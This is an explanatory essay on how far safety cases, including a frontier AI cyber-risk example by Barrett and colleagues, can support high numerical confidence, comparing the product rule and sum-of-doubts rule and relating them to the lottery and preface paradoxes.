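# Whether safety cases can support high-confidence probabilities when every supporting claim must be nearly certain

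## Safety cases and what confidence in them means

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Nuclear and railway engineers have long relied on safety cases, and some developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have now written them into their safety policies. The conclusion of a safety case is an unqualified claim that the system is safe enough. Anyone who has to act on that claim will want to know how confident to be in it, and a probability is the obvious way to express that confidence.

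In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a small piece of a safety case about AI-assisted cyberattacks. They found that even a modest 95% confidence in its conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each of seven parts. They doubted that anyone could be that confident, particularly about parts that concern an uncertain future.

A complete safety case has far more than seven parts. If Barrett and colleagues are right, it may be impossible for any safety case of realistic size to support high numerical confidence. If they are wrong, their arithmetic could be wrong, they could have divided up the argument badly, or they could be too pessimistic about evidence.

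### The parts of a safety case

A small everyday example comes from Holloway's *Understanding Assurance Cases* (2020), a NASA teaching series. ("Assurance case" is the general term, which also covers properties such as security.) A teenager called Jon wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game, and Jon's father would like to see a case for the claim that Tim is a safe driver. That is the top claim, the conclusion of the whole argument. The father can't check it directly, so he breaks it into subclaims that he can check:

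- Tim has met all the legal requirements for driving.
- Tim has never had an accident.
- People who know Tim regard him as a careful driver.
- Nothing in Tim's life at the moment would make him drive worse than usual.

Engineers call this step decomposition, and they repeat it until they reach claims that evidence can support directly, called leaf claims. The claim about legal requirements becomes a leaf claim when the father stops dividing it and asks to see Tim's licence.

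Even if all four subclaims are true, it does not follow that Tim drives safely unless these four topics cover everything that matters. The claim that they do is a side-claim, a condition that must hold for a step of the argument to be valid. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) retell the story and ask whether these are the most important topics and whether they are enough. They would want to see statistics and known risk factors for young male drivers before accepting the step. In industrial safety cases, a typical side-claim is that the engineers have found all the hazards and considered them singly and in combination. Logically, a side-claim is another premise, and the conclusion loses its support if the side-claim fails, just as it would if a subclaim failed. Any calculation of confidence therefore has to include a number for it.

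A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Barrett and colleagues use the customary names for three kinds. A rebutting defeater counts directly against the claim. If a neighbour saw Tim run a red light last week, her report is evidence against the claim that he is careful. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the quality of the evidence, as when the only source for Tim's clean accident record is Tim himself. The third kind, which philosophers call undercutting, breaks the link between the evidence and the claim without showing that either is false. If Tim passed his test a fortnight ago, his record may be accurate and still show very little, because he has had little time to have an accident.

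The cyberattack example has the same structure. The top claim of the full safety case is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Barrett and colleagues expanded one branch of an existing template for such a case, with invented details for illustration. In that branch, the developer claims that when a new kind of attack appears, it will take at most seven days to detect the attack and take the AI offline. Three leaf claims support this: monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day, staff update the safety case within another five days, and the AI goes offline within one day of the top claim becoming false. These add up to seven days only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends, so the decomposition needs a side-claim that there are no delays in between. Each leaf claim also has a side-claim. For the shutdown, the evidence is a successful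 test of the emergency protocol, and the side-claim is that the test resembled real conditions. The seven parts are therefore the three leaf claims, their three side-claims and the side-claim for the decomposition.

Barrett and colleagues also attached two defeaters to the seven-day example. Attackers working without AI have launched new kinds of attack that stayed hidden for weeks, and managers under pressure to keep a product running may not follow the shutdown protocol. The example is therefore not a strong argument as it stands, nor do Barrett and colleagues present it as one.

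### Where safety cases come from

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. They have since spread to fields including cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Rushby (2016), a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, said in a summer school lecture that trains and infusion pumps also had them. Feakins and colleagues count aerospace among the traditional users, but developers of software for commercial aircraft work to a standard called DO-178C, and Rushby presented safety cases as a possible alternative in his lecture.

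A standard essentially lists the evidence a developer must produce, while a safety case adds an explicit argument from that evidence to the conclusion. *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, a NASA report, describes this argument as the main innovation and says it should make safety cases quicker to adapt to new technology. Standards change slowly. For example, the aviation industry took a decade to revise DO-178B into DO-178C.

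This flexibility is a large part of the appeal of safety cases for AI, where developers take quite different approaches to safety. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, gave that reason when it set out its research on safety cases in 2024. It noted that Anthropic's plans for more dangerous models included "affirmative cases", and that Google DeepMind's conditions for deployment included a safety case tested by a red team (people whose job is to break the safeguards). AISI also acknowledged that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the time.

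Feakins and colleagues think the AI field has adopted the term "safety case" more than the practice. Engineers in other fields develop a safety case from the first design decisions through decommissioning, while AI developers, on their account, tend to argue at the end that testing found nothing bad. They also criticize the template that Barrett and colleagues expanded, because it put evidence directly beneath the claim of no risk from new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument in between. Barrett and colleagues supplied some of the missing argument, and the parts they added are the ones that now need numbers.

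### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

Confidence in a claim X here means the assessor's subjective probability, P(X), that X is true, as defined in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025). Doubt is 1 − P(X). An assessor who is 95% confident in a claim regards it as about as likely as drawing a white ball from an urn with 95 white balls and 5 black ones. Test results may inform this judgement, and several assessors may agree on it, but it is not a measured frequency.

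Barrett and colleagues describe confidence slightly differently in one place, as the probability that the argument adequately supports the top claim. The difference matters when confidence is low, because under this definition a confidence of zero means that the argument provides no support, not that the system is certainly dangerous. If a father finds the case for Tim worthless, for example, Tim may still be a good driver.

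Many claims already contain a probability. For example, "The system fails less than once in 10,000 uses" is a claim about how often something happens, and an assessor can be 60%, 95% or 99% confident that it is true. Bloomfield and Rushby call the failure rate an internal probability, because developers state and justify it within the argument, and they call the assessor's confidence external. On the same evidence, an engineer might have 60% confidence in "less than once in 10,000 uses" and 99% confidence in "less than once in 100 uses", because the second claim is much weaker. Whether developers should choose weaker claims for this reason depends on how decision-makers use the figures. An assessor with 95% confidence in the stricter claim also can't infer from that figure how high the failure rate would be if the claim were false, since it could be one in 9,000 or one in ten.

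Barrett and colleagues offer an analogy with weather forecasting. If a forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, and such forecasts have been wrong one time in twenty, she can add that she is 95% confident in this one, provided the past is a fair guide. The 95% is a property of her forecasting and the reasons behind it, and is separate from the forecast's claim about the weather. The analogy is helpful, but it makes the AI case look easier than it is, because a forecaster has years of daily results to count and nobody has a comparable run of frontier AI safety cases with known outcomes. An assessor therefore has to build the figure from judgements about the argument's parts.

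Bloomfield and Rushby suggest one way to decide which uncertainty belongs inside the claims and which belongs in external confidence. Developers could use the claims to handle uncertainty in the world, such as how many sensors will fail during a flight. They could use external confidence for uncertainty about the world, such as whether the evidence for some property is really conclusive. The boundary can blur, because a claim may itself take the form "95% confidence that reliability is better than x". Bloomfield and Rushby think that adding an external confidence figure to such a claim would be redundant. The boundary also blurs in the top claim of the cyber case, where the word "unacceptable" implies an unstated probability, since somebody has to decide what chance of what loss is acceptable.

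Developers can also infer a probability from compliance with a standard, which Bloomfield and Rushby call an indirect probability. DO-178C sorts aircraft software into levels by the risk it poses and requires more work at the higher levels. For instance, developers must write both high-level and low-level requirements at Levels A to C, but only high-level ones at Level D. Together with the aviation regulations, compliance with Level A indicates that software is suitable where a certain very low probability of failure is needed, and developers infer the software's probability of failure from this. The inference depends on the link between following the procedures and getting a low failure rate, which is supported more by the industry's good record than by any theory. In his 2016 lecture slides, Rushby concedes that "We don't really know why DO-178B worked". Frontier AI developers could not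 use this method, at least when Barrett and colleagues wrote in early 2025, because no equivalent standard existed for their systems.

The 95% and the 99.3% in the seven-day example are external confidence figures. Neither is a failure rate, and neither comes from a standard.

### The order of assessment in Assurance 2.0

Barrett and colleagues took their method from Assurance 2.0, an approach to building and assessing safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby set out the approach in a 2020 manifesto, *Assurance 2.0*, and have revised it several times since. Its distinctive feature is that assessors estimate probabilities last, after judging whether the argument is sound and then looking for defeaters.

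Soundness is a yes-or-no judgement that each step of the argument is valid and that its premises may be accepted as true. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats the safety case as an informal proof. The subclaims and side-claim in a step should together entail the claim above them. If they only suggest it, something is missing and the developers should find out what. This requirement is why Assurance 2.0 cases have so many side-claims, each of which turns a vague worry about a step into a premise that someone can examine.

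Leaf claims need different treatment, since no proof leads from a test result to a fact about the world. Here assessors ask whether the evidence carries enough weight to justify accepting the claim. High confidence alone won't settle it. Jon's father may have been nearly certain about Tim before he saw any evidence, in which case his certainty afterwards owes nothing to the licence. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend comparing confidence before and after. One measure, due to the economist John Maynard Keynes, is

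log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

where P(C) is confidence in the claim before the evidence and P(C | E) is confidence once the evidence is in. An expert who moves from 50% to 90% scores 0.26 (with logarithms to base 10), which they consider lukewarm. So probabilities do enter at this early stage, but only to help decide whether a premise gets in. Bloomfield and Rushby are content for assessors to apply the measures informally, and they advise against making any particular score a rigid criterion.

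The search for defeaters guards against developers seeing only what supports their case. Until someone resolves a defeater, the claim it affects counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, including the top-level claim. Investigation may show that the doubt was a false alarm, or it may reveal a real flaw, in which case the developers have to change the argument or the system. They may also accept the doubt as a residual one if they can show that the risk is small. For example, a system built to withstand two simultaneous faults could always encounter a third, and at some point the engineers accept that risk. Small doubts can still add up, and Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to keep count of them. Ten unresolved warnings from an automatic code checker might be tolerable where a hundred would not be.

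In practice these two stages overlap. The 2022 report says that assessors can check validity and defeaters in either order, and a surprising number at the end can lead them to recheck the logic. But they don't calculate confidence for an argument that has failed on soundness. In the 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a side-claim, that the list of hazards is complete, in which assessors have only 0.01% confidence. Multiplying that figure through the argument would be pointless, because no one could honestly accept such a premise as true, so the case is unsound.

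Calculating a probability is still useful once a case is sound and its defeaters are dealt with, because soundness has no degrees. Suppose a developer replaces a demanding form of software testing with a laxer one and lowers the threshold for evidence to match. The case remains sound, but anyone would trust its conclusion less. A probability can reflect that loss of trust, which helps a company decide how much assurance work a low-risk system deserves. Bloomfield and Rushby set no numerical threshold for accepting a premise, so two assessors may agree that a case is sound while one has 90% confidence in every leaf claim and the other has 99.9%. Their calculated confidence in the top claim will then differ greatly.

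## Why a 95% conclusion needs supporting claims at about 99.3%

In the seven-day example, an assessor who gives each of the seven parts 90% ends up with roughly 48% confidence that the AI will be offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. An assessor who gives each part 99.9% ends up above 99%. Two short rules produce figures like these, and they are easiest to follow with concrete numbers. Barrett and colleagues invented some for illustration:

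| Part | Assigned probability | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day, given the evidence | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Side-claim about the evidence for detection | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days, given the evidence | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Side-claim about the evidence for updating | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| The AI goes offline within one day, given the evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 |
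| Side-claim that the shutdown test resembled real conditions | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Side-claim that there are no delays between the three activities | 0.8 | 0.2 |

An assigned probability is one that assessors supply themselves because they can't calculate it from other numbers in the argument. Each leaf claim needs two: the probability that the claim is true if the evidence is what it appears to be, and the probability that the evidence is what it appears to be. The seventh assigned probability is for the decomposition.

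Only the 0.6 looks alarming on its own, but together these numbers give a confidence of 0.17 under one rule and zero under the other.

### What both rules take for granted

If all seven parts are true, the three activities take at most seven days in total, so the seven-day claim must be true as well. It follows that the claim is at least as probable as the seven parts taken together:

P(seven-day claim) ≥ P(all seven parts are true)

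The inequality might not hold if the parts only suggested the claim. *Assurance 2.0* has a stopgap for such steps, in which developers add the side-claim "something missing here" and leave it without evidence until they find the gap. On a strict calculation, Bloomfield and Rushby would give that side-claim zero confidence, which would reduce confidence in the top claim to zero as well.

Barrett and colleagues write an equals sign in place of the inequality above. This treats the seven parts as necessary as well as sufficient for the claim, which is a simplification. If detection takes two days and the update takes three, for example, the leaf claim about detection is false, but the AI can still be offline on the sixth day. The probability that all seven parts are true is therefore a minimum for the probability of the seven-day claim. How much higher the real probability is depends on how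 often time saved in one activity makes up for time lost in another, which the example does not quantify. Each part therefore needs a probability of 99.3% for the argument alone to justify 95% confidence, but the claim could be 95% probable for reasons the argument leaves out.

### The product rule

For any two statements A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

where P(B | A) is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. Take the shutdown. The assessors are 70% confident that the test resembled real conditions. Supposing that it did, they are 80% confident that the AI would go offline within a day. They should then be 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% confident in both.

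The same step works for any number of parts. For three, it gives

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

and so on up to seven. So far this is exact and assumes nothing. It becomes the product rule when the assessors replace each conditional probability with the plain one, so that confidence in the higher claim is simply the product of the confidences below it:

P(all seven parts are true) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

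Barrett and colleagues justify the replacement by assuming that the parts are independent, meaning that learning some are true would not change the probability of the others. They have doubts about this assumption because one team with one budget may be responsible for all three activities, and dependence can move the true figure in either direction.

In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby justified the multiplication differently. Every claim in a sound case has to be true, so they argue that someone who judges one claim already assumes the others. On this view, the probability that person gives for B is "really" P(B | A), and multiplying is correct even if A and B are connected. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, had earlier suggested a convention that fits this reading, though he meant it for a different problem. Some claims make no sense unless another claim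 holds, such as "x/y is greater than 3" when y might be zero. He therefore proposed interpreting each subclaim on the supposition that the subclaims before it in the same step are true, which is the order of suppositions in the formula for three parts.

Assessors who followed that convention could use the product rule without assuming independence, but people may not do this unprompted. For example, someone estimating whether managers would shut down a profitable product probably doesn't start by assuming that the monitoring works perfectly.

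With the illustrative numbers, confidence is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for detection, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the update and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for the shutdown. Multiplying these by 0.8 for the absence of delays gives 0.17. Barrett and colleagues round this to 0.2 when they compare the two rules.

They also calculated the effect of refuting the example's two defeaters. Refuting the one about attacks that stay hidden for weeks might raise the probability for detection from 0.6 to 0.85, which would raise the result from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting the one about managers ignoring the protocol might raise the probability for the shutdown from 0.8 to 0.9, which would raise the result only to 0.20. Refuting both would give 0.28, so the case would still be more likely than not to contain a false part after the developers had answered every objection on the list.

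### The sum-of-doubts rule

The other rule works with doubts. The seven-day claim can be false only if at least one of the seven parts is false. For two parts, the probability of that is

P(A false or B false) = P(A false) + P(B false) − P(both false)

The last term is there because the first two count the overlap twice. It can't be negative, so leaving it out can only make the total larger:

P(A false or B false) ≤ P(A false) + P(B false)

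Adding the other parts one at a time gives the general rule, that doubt in the higher claim is at most the sum of the doubts below it. In terms of confidence, for seven parts,

P(seven-day claim) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇ − 6

The number subtracted at the end is always one less than the number of parts.

The doubts in the illustrative example add up to 1.5, so the formula gives a minimum of −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to zero. Every probability is at least zero, so the rule provides no information here. It would still provide none if the developers refuted both defeaters, because the doubts would add up to 1.15.

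The doubts add up exactly when the failures are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can happen together. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly write that the doubts add up exactly when the failures are independent, and they list independence among the assumptions behind the bound. If two claims each have 10% doubt and are independent, both are false 1% of the time, so the chance that at least one is false is 10% + 10% − 1% = 19%. It reaches 20% only if they can't both be false. The bound also holds without independence, because the derivation drops the overlap whatever its size.

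The slip doesn't affect the 99.3%, but it could mislead someone choosing between the rules, because the main advantage of the sum-of-doubts rule is that it holds however the parts are connected.

A lottery shows how the rules differ. Suppose there are 100 tickets and exactly one will win, so you can be 99% confident that any given ticket will lose. The product rule gives a probability of 0.99^100, or about 37%, that every ticket will lose, even though one must win. The sum-of-doubts rule gives 100 × 1% = 100% doubt, which is correct because two tickets can't both win. The sum-of-doubts rule is cautious, but nobody could tighten it without knowing something about how the failures are related.

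### From Boole to Adams

The sum-of-doubts rule is much older than safety cases. It rests on an inequality named after the nineteenth-century logician George Boole, under which the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. In the 1930s the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived the matching limits on the probability that several statements are all true. For n statements, his lower limit is the sum of their probabilities minus (n − 1), or zero if that is negative. Bloomfield and Rushby now identify their sum-of-doubts rule with this lower limit. Fréchet's upper limit is the smallest of the probabilities, which is 0.6 in the illustrative example.

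The philosopher Ernest Adams connected the bound with logic. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the uncertainties transmitted from premises to conclusions in deductive inferences*, define the uncertainty of a proposition as the probability that it is false, which is the same as doubt. They state a theorem that the uncertainty of the conclusion of a deductively sound inference cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The reasoning is the same as for the seven-day claim. If the conclusion follows from the premises but is false, at least one premise must be false, and Boole's inequality limits the probability of that.

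The theorem covers any valid argument, whatever the steps between the premises and the conclusion. Rushby applied it to assurance cases in 2015. If confidence in each of ten leaf claims is 99%, confidence in the top claim must be at least 90%, whether the argument reaches it in one step or in ten. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the layers in between don't affect the product rule either, since confidence in the top claim is the product of all the assigned probabilities. This is why Barrett and colleagues could treat the seven-day example as seven numbers, even though its argument has two levels.

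Adams's theorem has a limitation, which Rushby illustrates with an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson. Someone draws a card from a shuffled pack and tells you that it is an ace. The probability that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. If it is the ace of hearts, it must be red, but the probability of red stays at one half because half the aces are red, as is half the pack. The theorem still holds, since one half is more than a quarter, but the evidence supports the premise without supporting the conclusion that follows from it. A high calculated confidence in a top claim therefore doesn't show that the evidence raised that confidence. Rushby advises demanding evidence for every aspect of a claim, which here would mean evidence for "hearts" as well as for "ace".

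### Solving for 95%

Barrett and colleagues then turned the calculation around. They supposed that a decision-maker wants 95% confidence in the seven-day claim and asked what the seven assigned probabilities would have to be if they were all equal. With p for the common value, the sum-of-doubts rule gives

0.95 = 7p − 6, so p = 6.95 / 7 = 99.286%

and the product rule gives

0.95 = p^7, so p = 0.95^(1/7) = 99.270%

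Assessors can be at least 95% confident in a claim with seven parts if the chance that each part is false is about one in 140. An urn with 1,400 balls illustrates this. Ten balls are marked for each part, and drawing one of those ten means that the part is false. If no ball has two marks, 70 balls are marked, which is 5% of the urn. If some balls have several marks, fewer balls are marked and confidence in the claim is higher.

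The 99.3% applies to each assigned probability. A leaf claim combines two of these probabilities, so confidence in the claim itself is lower, at about 98.5%. An assessor who is 99.3% confident in each leaf claim, after allowing for doubts about the evidence, is more confident than the calculation requires.

The two rules differed a good deal on the illustrative numbers, and here they differ by less than two hundredths of a percentage point. The reason is visible if you multiply out the product. With the same doubt d in each part,

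(1 − d)^7 = 1 − 7d + 21d² − 35d³ + …

The first two terms on the right are the sum-of-doubts result. When d is 0.00714, the next term is about 0.001, so the product rule gives 95.1% where the sum-of-doubts rule gives 95%. When d is 0.2, close to the average in the illustrative numbers, that term is 0.84, and the two rules give very different results.

Bloomfield and Rushby give this explanation too. They say that agreement requires d to be small, but strictly the total doubt, n × d for n parts, has to be small. In an example from Rushby's 2015 report, which uses the same numbers as the lottery, 100 leaf claims with 1% doubt in each give a confidence of zero by Adams's theorem and 37% by the product rule.

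Bloomfield and Rushby also applied the two rules to single steps of different sizes. For a step with three subclaims and a side-claim, 99% confidence in each gives 96% by both rules, while 90% in each gives 66% by the product rule and 60% by sum of doubts. With five subclaims and a side-claim, all at 90%, the product rule gives 53% and sum of doubts gives 40%. One weak claim can also lower the result a lot. With three subclaims at 95% and the side-claim at 80%, the product rule gives 69% and sum of doubts gives 65%.

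Developers gain almost nothing by switching from the sum-of-doubts rule to the product rule when the target is high, because the two rules give nearly the same result when total doubt is small. For a 95% target, the product rule allows at most 2.6% more doubt in each part than the sum-of-doubts rule, however many parts there are. For a 99% target, the difference is about 0.5%.

### Larger arguments and stricter targets

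Nothing in the calculation is special to seven parts or to 95%. For n parts of equal confidence p and a target T, the sum-of-doubts rule requires

p = 1 − (1 − T) / n

and the product rule requires

p = T^(1/n)

The table below gives results for arguments of several sizes. For the 99% and 99.9% targets, the two rules give the same values to the number of digits shown.

| Number of assigned probabilities | 95% target, sum of doubts | 95% target, product | 99% target, either rule | 99.9% target, either rule |
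|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.286% | 99.270% | 99.857% | 99.9857% |
| 20 | 99.750% | 99.744% | 99.950% | 99.9950% |
| 50 | 99.900% | 99.897% | 99.980% | 99.9980% |
| 100 | 99.950% | 99.949% | 99.990% | 99.9990% |

With a 95% target, assessors can have a doubt of one in 140 about each part if there are seven parts, but only one in 2,000 if there are 100. With 100 parts and a 99.9% target, the limit is one in 100,000. The columns for stricter targets are relevant because Barrett and colleagues think 95% may easily be too low for a high-risk system.

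A hundred parts is a realistic number for a safety case. Diemert and Weber (2026), in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, counted the elements of six published cases, including one for the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The cases averaged 144 claims and 110 items of evidence. The number of items of evidence ranged from 54, for a ventilator, to 165.

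These counts only roughly indicate how many probabilities assessors would have to assign, since side-claims may need their own and assessors may judge several items of evidence together. But if each item needed one probability, a 95% target would require about 99.91% for each item in the ventilator case and 99.97% in the largest case. To estimate how long such assessments take, Diemert and Weber assumed an average of five minutes for each judgement about evidence, which is little time to work out whether a doubt is one in 200 or one in 2,000.

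The requirement also becomes stricter when the claim with the 95% target sits higher in the argument. The seven-day claim is one of at least two claims supporting the claim that the AI poses no risk from new kinds of cyberattack, which is one of two claims supporting the top claim. Suppose the developers want 95% confidence in the top claim, split the allowed 5% doubt equally between its two branches, and give the seven-day claim half of its branch's share. The seven-day claim can then have at most 1.25% doubt, so each of its seven parts would need about 99.82% confidence, even with no doubt allowed for the side-claims higher up.

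Bloomfield and Rushby worked in the other direction, starting with 99% confidence in each part of a step with three subclaims and a side-claim, then stacking such steps on top of one another. By the product rule, confidence was 96% after one level, 85% after two, 52% after three and 7% after four. A four-level argument of this shape has 256 assigned probabilities, and each would have to be about 99.98% to give 95% confidence at the top. Bloomfield and Rushby took the drop as a sign that the absolute figures from such generic calculations may be of little direct use, and by 2025 they no longer recommended either rule for general use.

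### Sharing out the doubt

Assessors will rarely be equally confident in every part. A 95% target allows five percentage points of doubt in total, and under the sum-of-doubts rule the developers can divide those points among the parts as they like. The product rule gives almost the same results at this level of confidence.

No part can fall below 95%, whichever rule the assessors choose, because the probability that all seven parts are true can't exceed that of the least probable part. A part at exactly 95% uses the whole five-point allowance for doubt, so the other six have to be certain. All seven illustrative numbers are below 95%, and the two highest are 0.9. If the developers left one part at 0.9 and made the other six certain, they would still reach only 90%.

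Barrett and colleagues chose equal shares because this choice keeps the highest probability that anyone has to justify as low as possible. If one part gets more than its share of 0.714 points, at least one other part must get less. For example, suppose the most anyone can justify is a 97% probability that the managers would shut the AI down on time. This uses three of the five points and leaves two for the other six parts, each of which now needs 99.67%.

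In 2015, Rushby asked how developers should relax the evidence for less critical systems. He started from ten leaf claims at 99%. Weakening one of them to 50% reduces confidence in the top claim to 41% by Adams's theorem and 46% by the product rule. Weakening all ten to 95% gives 50% and 60%, respectively. Rushby saw this as a reason to lower the threshold slightly for every claim rather than a lot for a few, although he noted the objection that some claims matter more than others.

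His comparison isn't quite like for like, because weakening the one claim adds 49 points of doubt and weakening all ten adds only 40. If all ten were weakened equally to match the first version's total doubt, each would be at 94.1%. Adams's theorem, which sums the doubts, would again give 41%, but the product rule would give 54% instead of the 46% it gives when one claim is weakened. So the way developers distribute a given amount of doubt makes no difference under Adams's theorem, while an even spread gives a higher result under the product rule. With a budget of five points and seven parts, that gain is at most about a tenth of a percentage point. Cost is a better reason to divide the doubt unevenly, since developers can leave more of it where further evidence would be expensive and remove it where evidence is cheap.

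The required probability is lower if some of the supporting claims are certain. If three of the seven are certain, splitting the five percentage points of doubt equally among the other four means each needs 98.75%, or 98.73% by the product rule. Barrett and colleagues allow certainty for some leaf claims, such as the claim in the same cyber safety case that the AI did not score above a particular baseline in an evaluation. The evidence is the evaluation result itself, so the claim follows directly and its probability given that evidence can be 1.

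But a claim of that kind is only about a measurement. The developers still have to infer from the score what attackers could do with the AI, and that inference is uncertain. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly distinguish claims about "something measured", which they normally treat as certain given the evidence, from claims about "something useful", which they do not. The three leaf claims in the seven-day example are all of the second kind, because they concern what monitoring systems, staff and managers will do during an attack that nobody has seen yet.

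## Whether the loss of confidence is real or comes from how the argument is divided

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about whether a long argument really deserves less confidence than any of its parts. The loss may instead come from the assessors, who may have given the parts lower probabilities than they deserved when dividing up the claim.

### The lottery and the preface

On the threshold view of belief, you believe a statement whenever its probability reaches some threshold, such as 99%. In the earlier lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, you would therefore believe of each ticket that it will lose. But *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) points out that two given tickets have only a 98% probability of both losing. That probability falls by another percentage point with each further ticket, to 50% for 50 tickets and zero for all 100. Most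 people also accept a conjunction rule, which says that if you believe A and believe B, you may believe "A and B". With that rule, you would believe that every ticket will lose while knowing that one will win.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg published this lottery paradox in 1961. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (2013) explains that a stricter threshold doesn't remove the paradox, because a bigger lottery brings the contradiction back. If the threshold is 99.9%, the contradiction arises with 1,000 tickets.

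David Makinson's 1965 preface paradox is closer to a safety case. An author has checked every statement in her book and believes each one, yet she writes in the preface that the book surely contains mistakes, because long books do. If the book has 300 statements, each 99% likely to be true, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that it has no mistakes is about 5%. It seems reasonable for her to believe each statement while doubting that all of them are true.

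The book might contain no mistakes, unlike a lottery, which must have a winner. A safety case is like the book, since all its claims could be true. The published cases that Diemert and Weber counted had 110 items of evidence on average. If each item contributed one probability of 99%, the product rule would give about 33%. This kind of loss is real. Any mistakes in the book are there however the author divides it into statements, so dividing it didn't create her doubt.

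### Giving up the threshold or giving up conjunction

One reply to the paradoxes is that high probability isn't enough for belief. The philosopher Isaac Levi accepts a statement only if it is demonstrably consistent with what he has already accepted, which prevents the contradiction in the lottery. A more radical version is to believe nothing uncertain and reason with probabilities throughout. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, grants that this is possible in principle but thinks it misdescribes science and engineering. Someone designing a tool takes the strength of the steel as given, although the published figure could be wrong.

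Kyburg keeps the threshold and gives up the conjunction rule. Suppose a lottery is just large enough that each ticket's probability of losing meets his threshold. He would simply answer "no" if asked whether a particular ticket will win, but if asked whether two given tickets will both lose, he would say that he doesn't know and give the probability. He sees no hopeless inconsistency in this, as long as he never combines his separate beliefs without checking the probability of the combination.

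Kyburg's reply means that accepting each premise of a valid argument doesn't oblige you to accept the conclusion unless you are also willing to accept all the premises together. He counts this as an advantage, since a conclusion that rests on one premise surely differs from one that rests on a great many.

### What the paradoxes mean for Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 uses both a threshold and the conjunction rule. A leaf claim with strong enough evidence is treated as a "settled fact", a term from Rushby's *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015). A higher claim counts as true if all its subclaims do.

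In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) do something similar without probabilities. They mark a leaf claim as true if the evidence points clearly one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the method behind it is sound. Any other leaf claim is "uncertain" unless the assessors can treat it as an assumption that somebody controls. One uncertain claim normally makes the top claim uncertain. But if all the leaf claims are true, however many there are, the top claim is also true.

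Assurance 2.0 handles the lottery well because its threshold also depends on how much the evidence changed the assessors' confidence. Someone who knows only the size of the lottery is 99% confident that ticket 17 will lose, and has no evidence about that ticket to change the figure. Keynes's measure of the change is log(0.99 / 0.99) = 0, so Assurance 2.0 would not accept the claim as a premise.

The preface is harder to deal with, because the author has checked every statement and each one therefore has evidence of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a measure of support, due to Shogenji, that does obey a conjunction rule:

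1 − log P(C | E) / log P(C)

If several independent claims each score above some threshold on this measure, so does their conjunction. A claim whose probability rises from 50% to 99% scores 0.986. The conjunction of a hundred such claims also scores 0.986, because both logarithms become a hundred times larger. So in one sense the evidence supports the whole book as well as it supports each statement. The chance that all hundred statements were true was less than one in 10^30 before the author checked anything, and 37% afterwards. But a decision-maker who needs all hundred to be true still faces a 63% chance that at least one is false.

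Confidence can still be lost when each claim is judged on the supposition that the earlier ones are true. *Probabilistic Acceptance* describes a lottery in which you accept that one ticket will lose and then use this to judge the next. With 1,000 tickets, one winner and a 99% threshold for acceptance, the first ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so you accept that it will. Once you have accepted that 900 tickets will lose, 100 remain, and the next one still has a 99% chance of losing, so you accept that too. Every step met the threshold, but the probability that all 901 tickets lose is 9.9%.

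Soundness alone therefore can't justify high confidence in a long argument. If Kyburg is right, assessors also have to ask whether they accept all the leaf claims together, and Assurance 2.0 leaves that question to the probability calculation at the end. Bloomfield and Rushby call soundness the critical property and the calculation a useful but inexact addition. For a case with a hundred leaf claims, the calculation seems more important than they suggest.

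### The penalty on thorough arguments

There is also good reason to think that some of the loss comes from how the argument is divided. Under either rule, adding a claim that is less than certain lowers the result. Barrett and colleagues note that a safety case may have more claims because it is more thorough, and will tend to score lower as a result.

Suppose each of the seven parts of the seven-day example is at 99.3%, which multiplies to 95.2%. A reviewer notices that the shutdown depends on someone being on duty at night, and adds this as an eighth part at 99.8%. The result falls to 95.0%. If the assessors had overlooked night staffing, the old result was too high and the new one corrects it. But if they had already allowed for it when they gave the shutdown 99.3%, they are counting the same doubt twice. They should then raise the shutdown figure to 99.5%, which brings the result back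 to 95.2%.

Removing claims raises the overall confidence. In the illustrative version of the example, deleting the side-claim that the shutdown test resembled real conditions raises it from 0.17 to 0.25. The developers would gain as much by refuting the defeater about attacks that stay hidden for weeks, but that would take real work.

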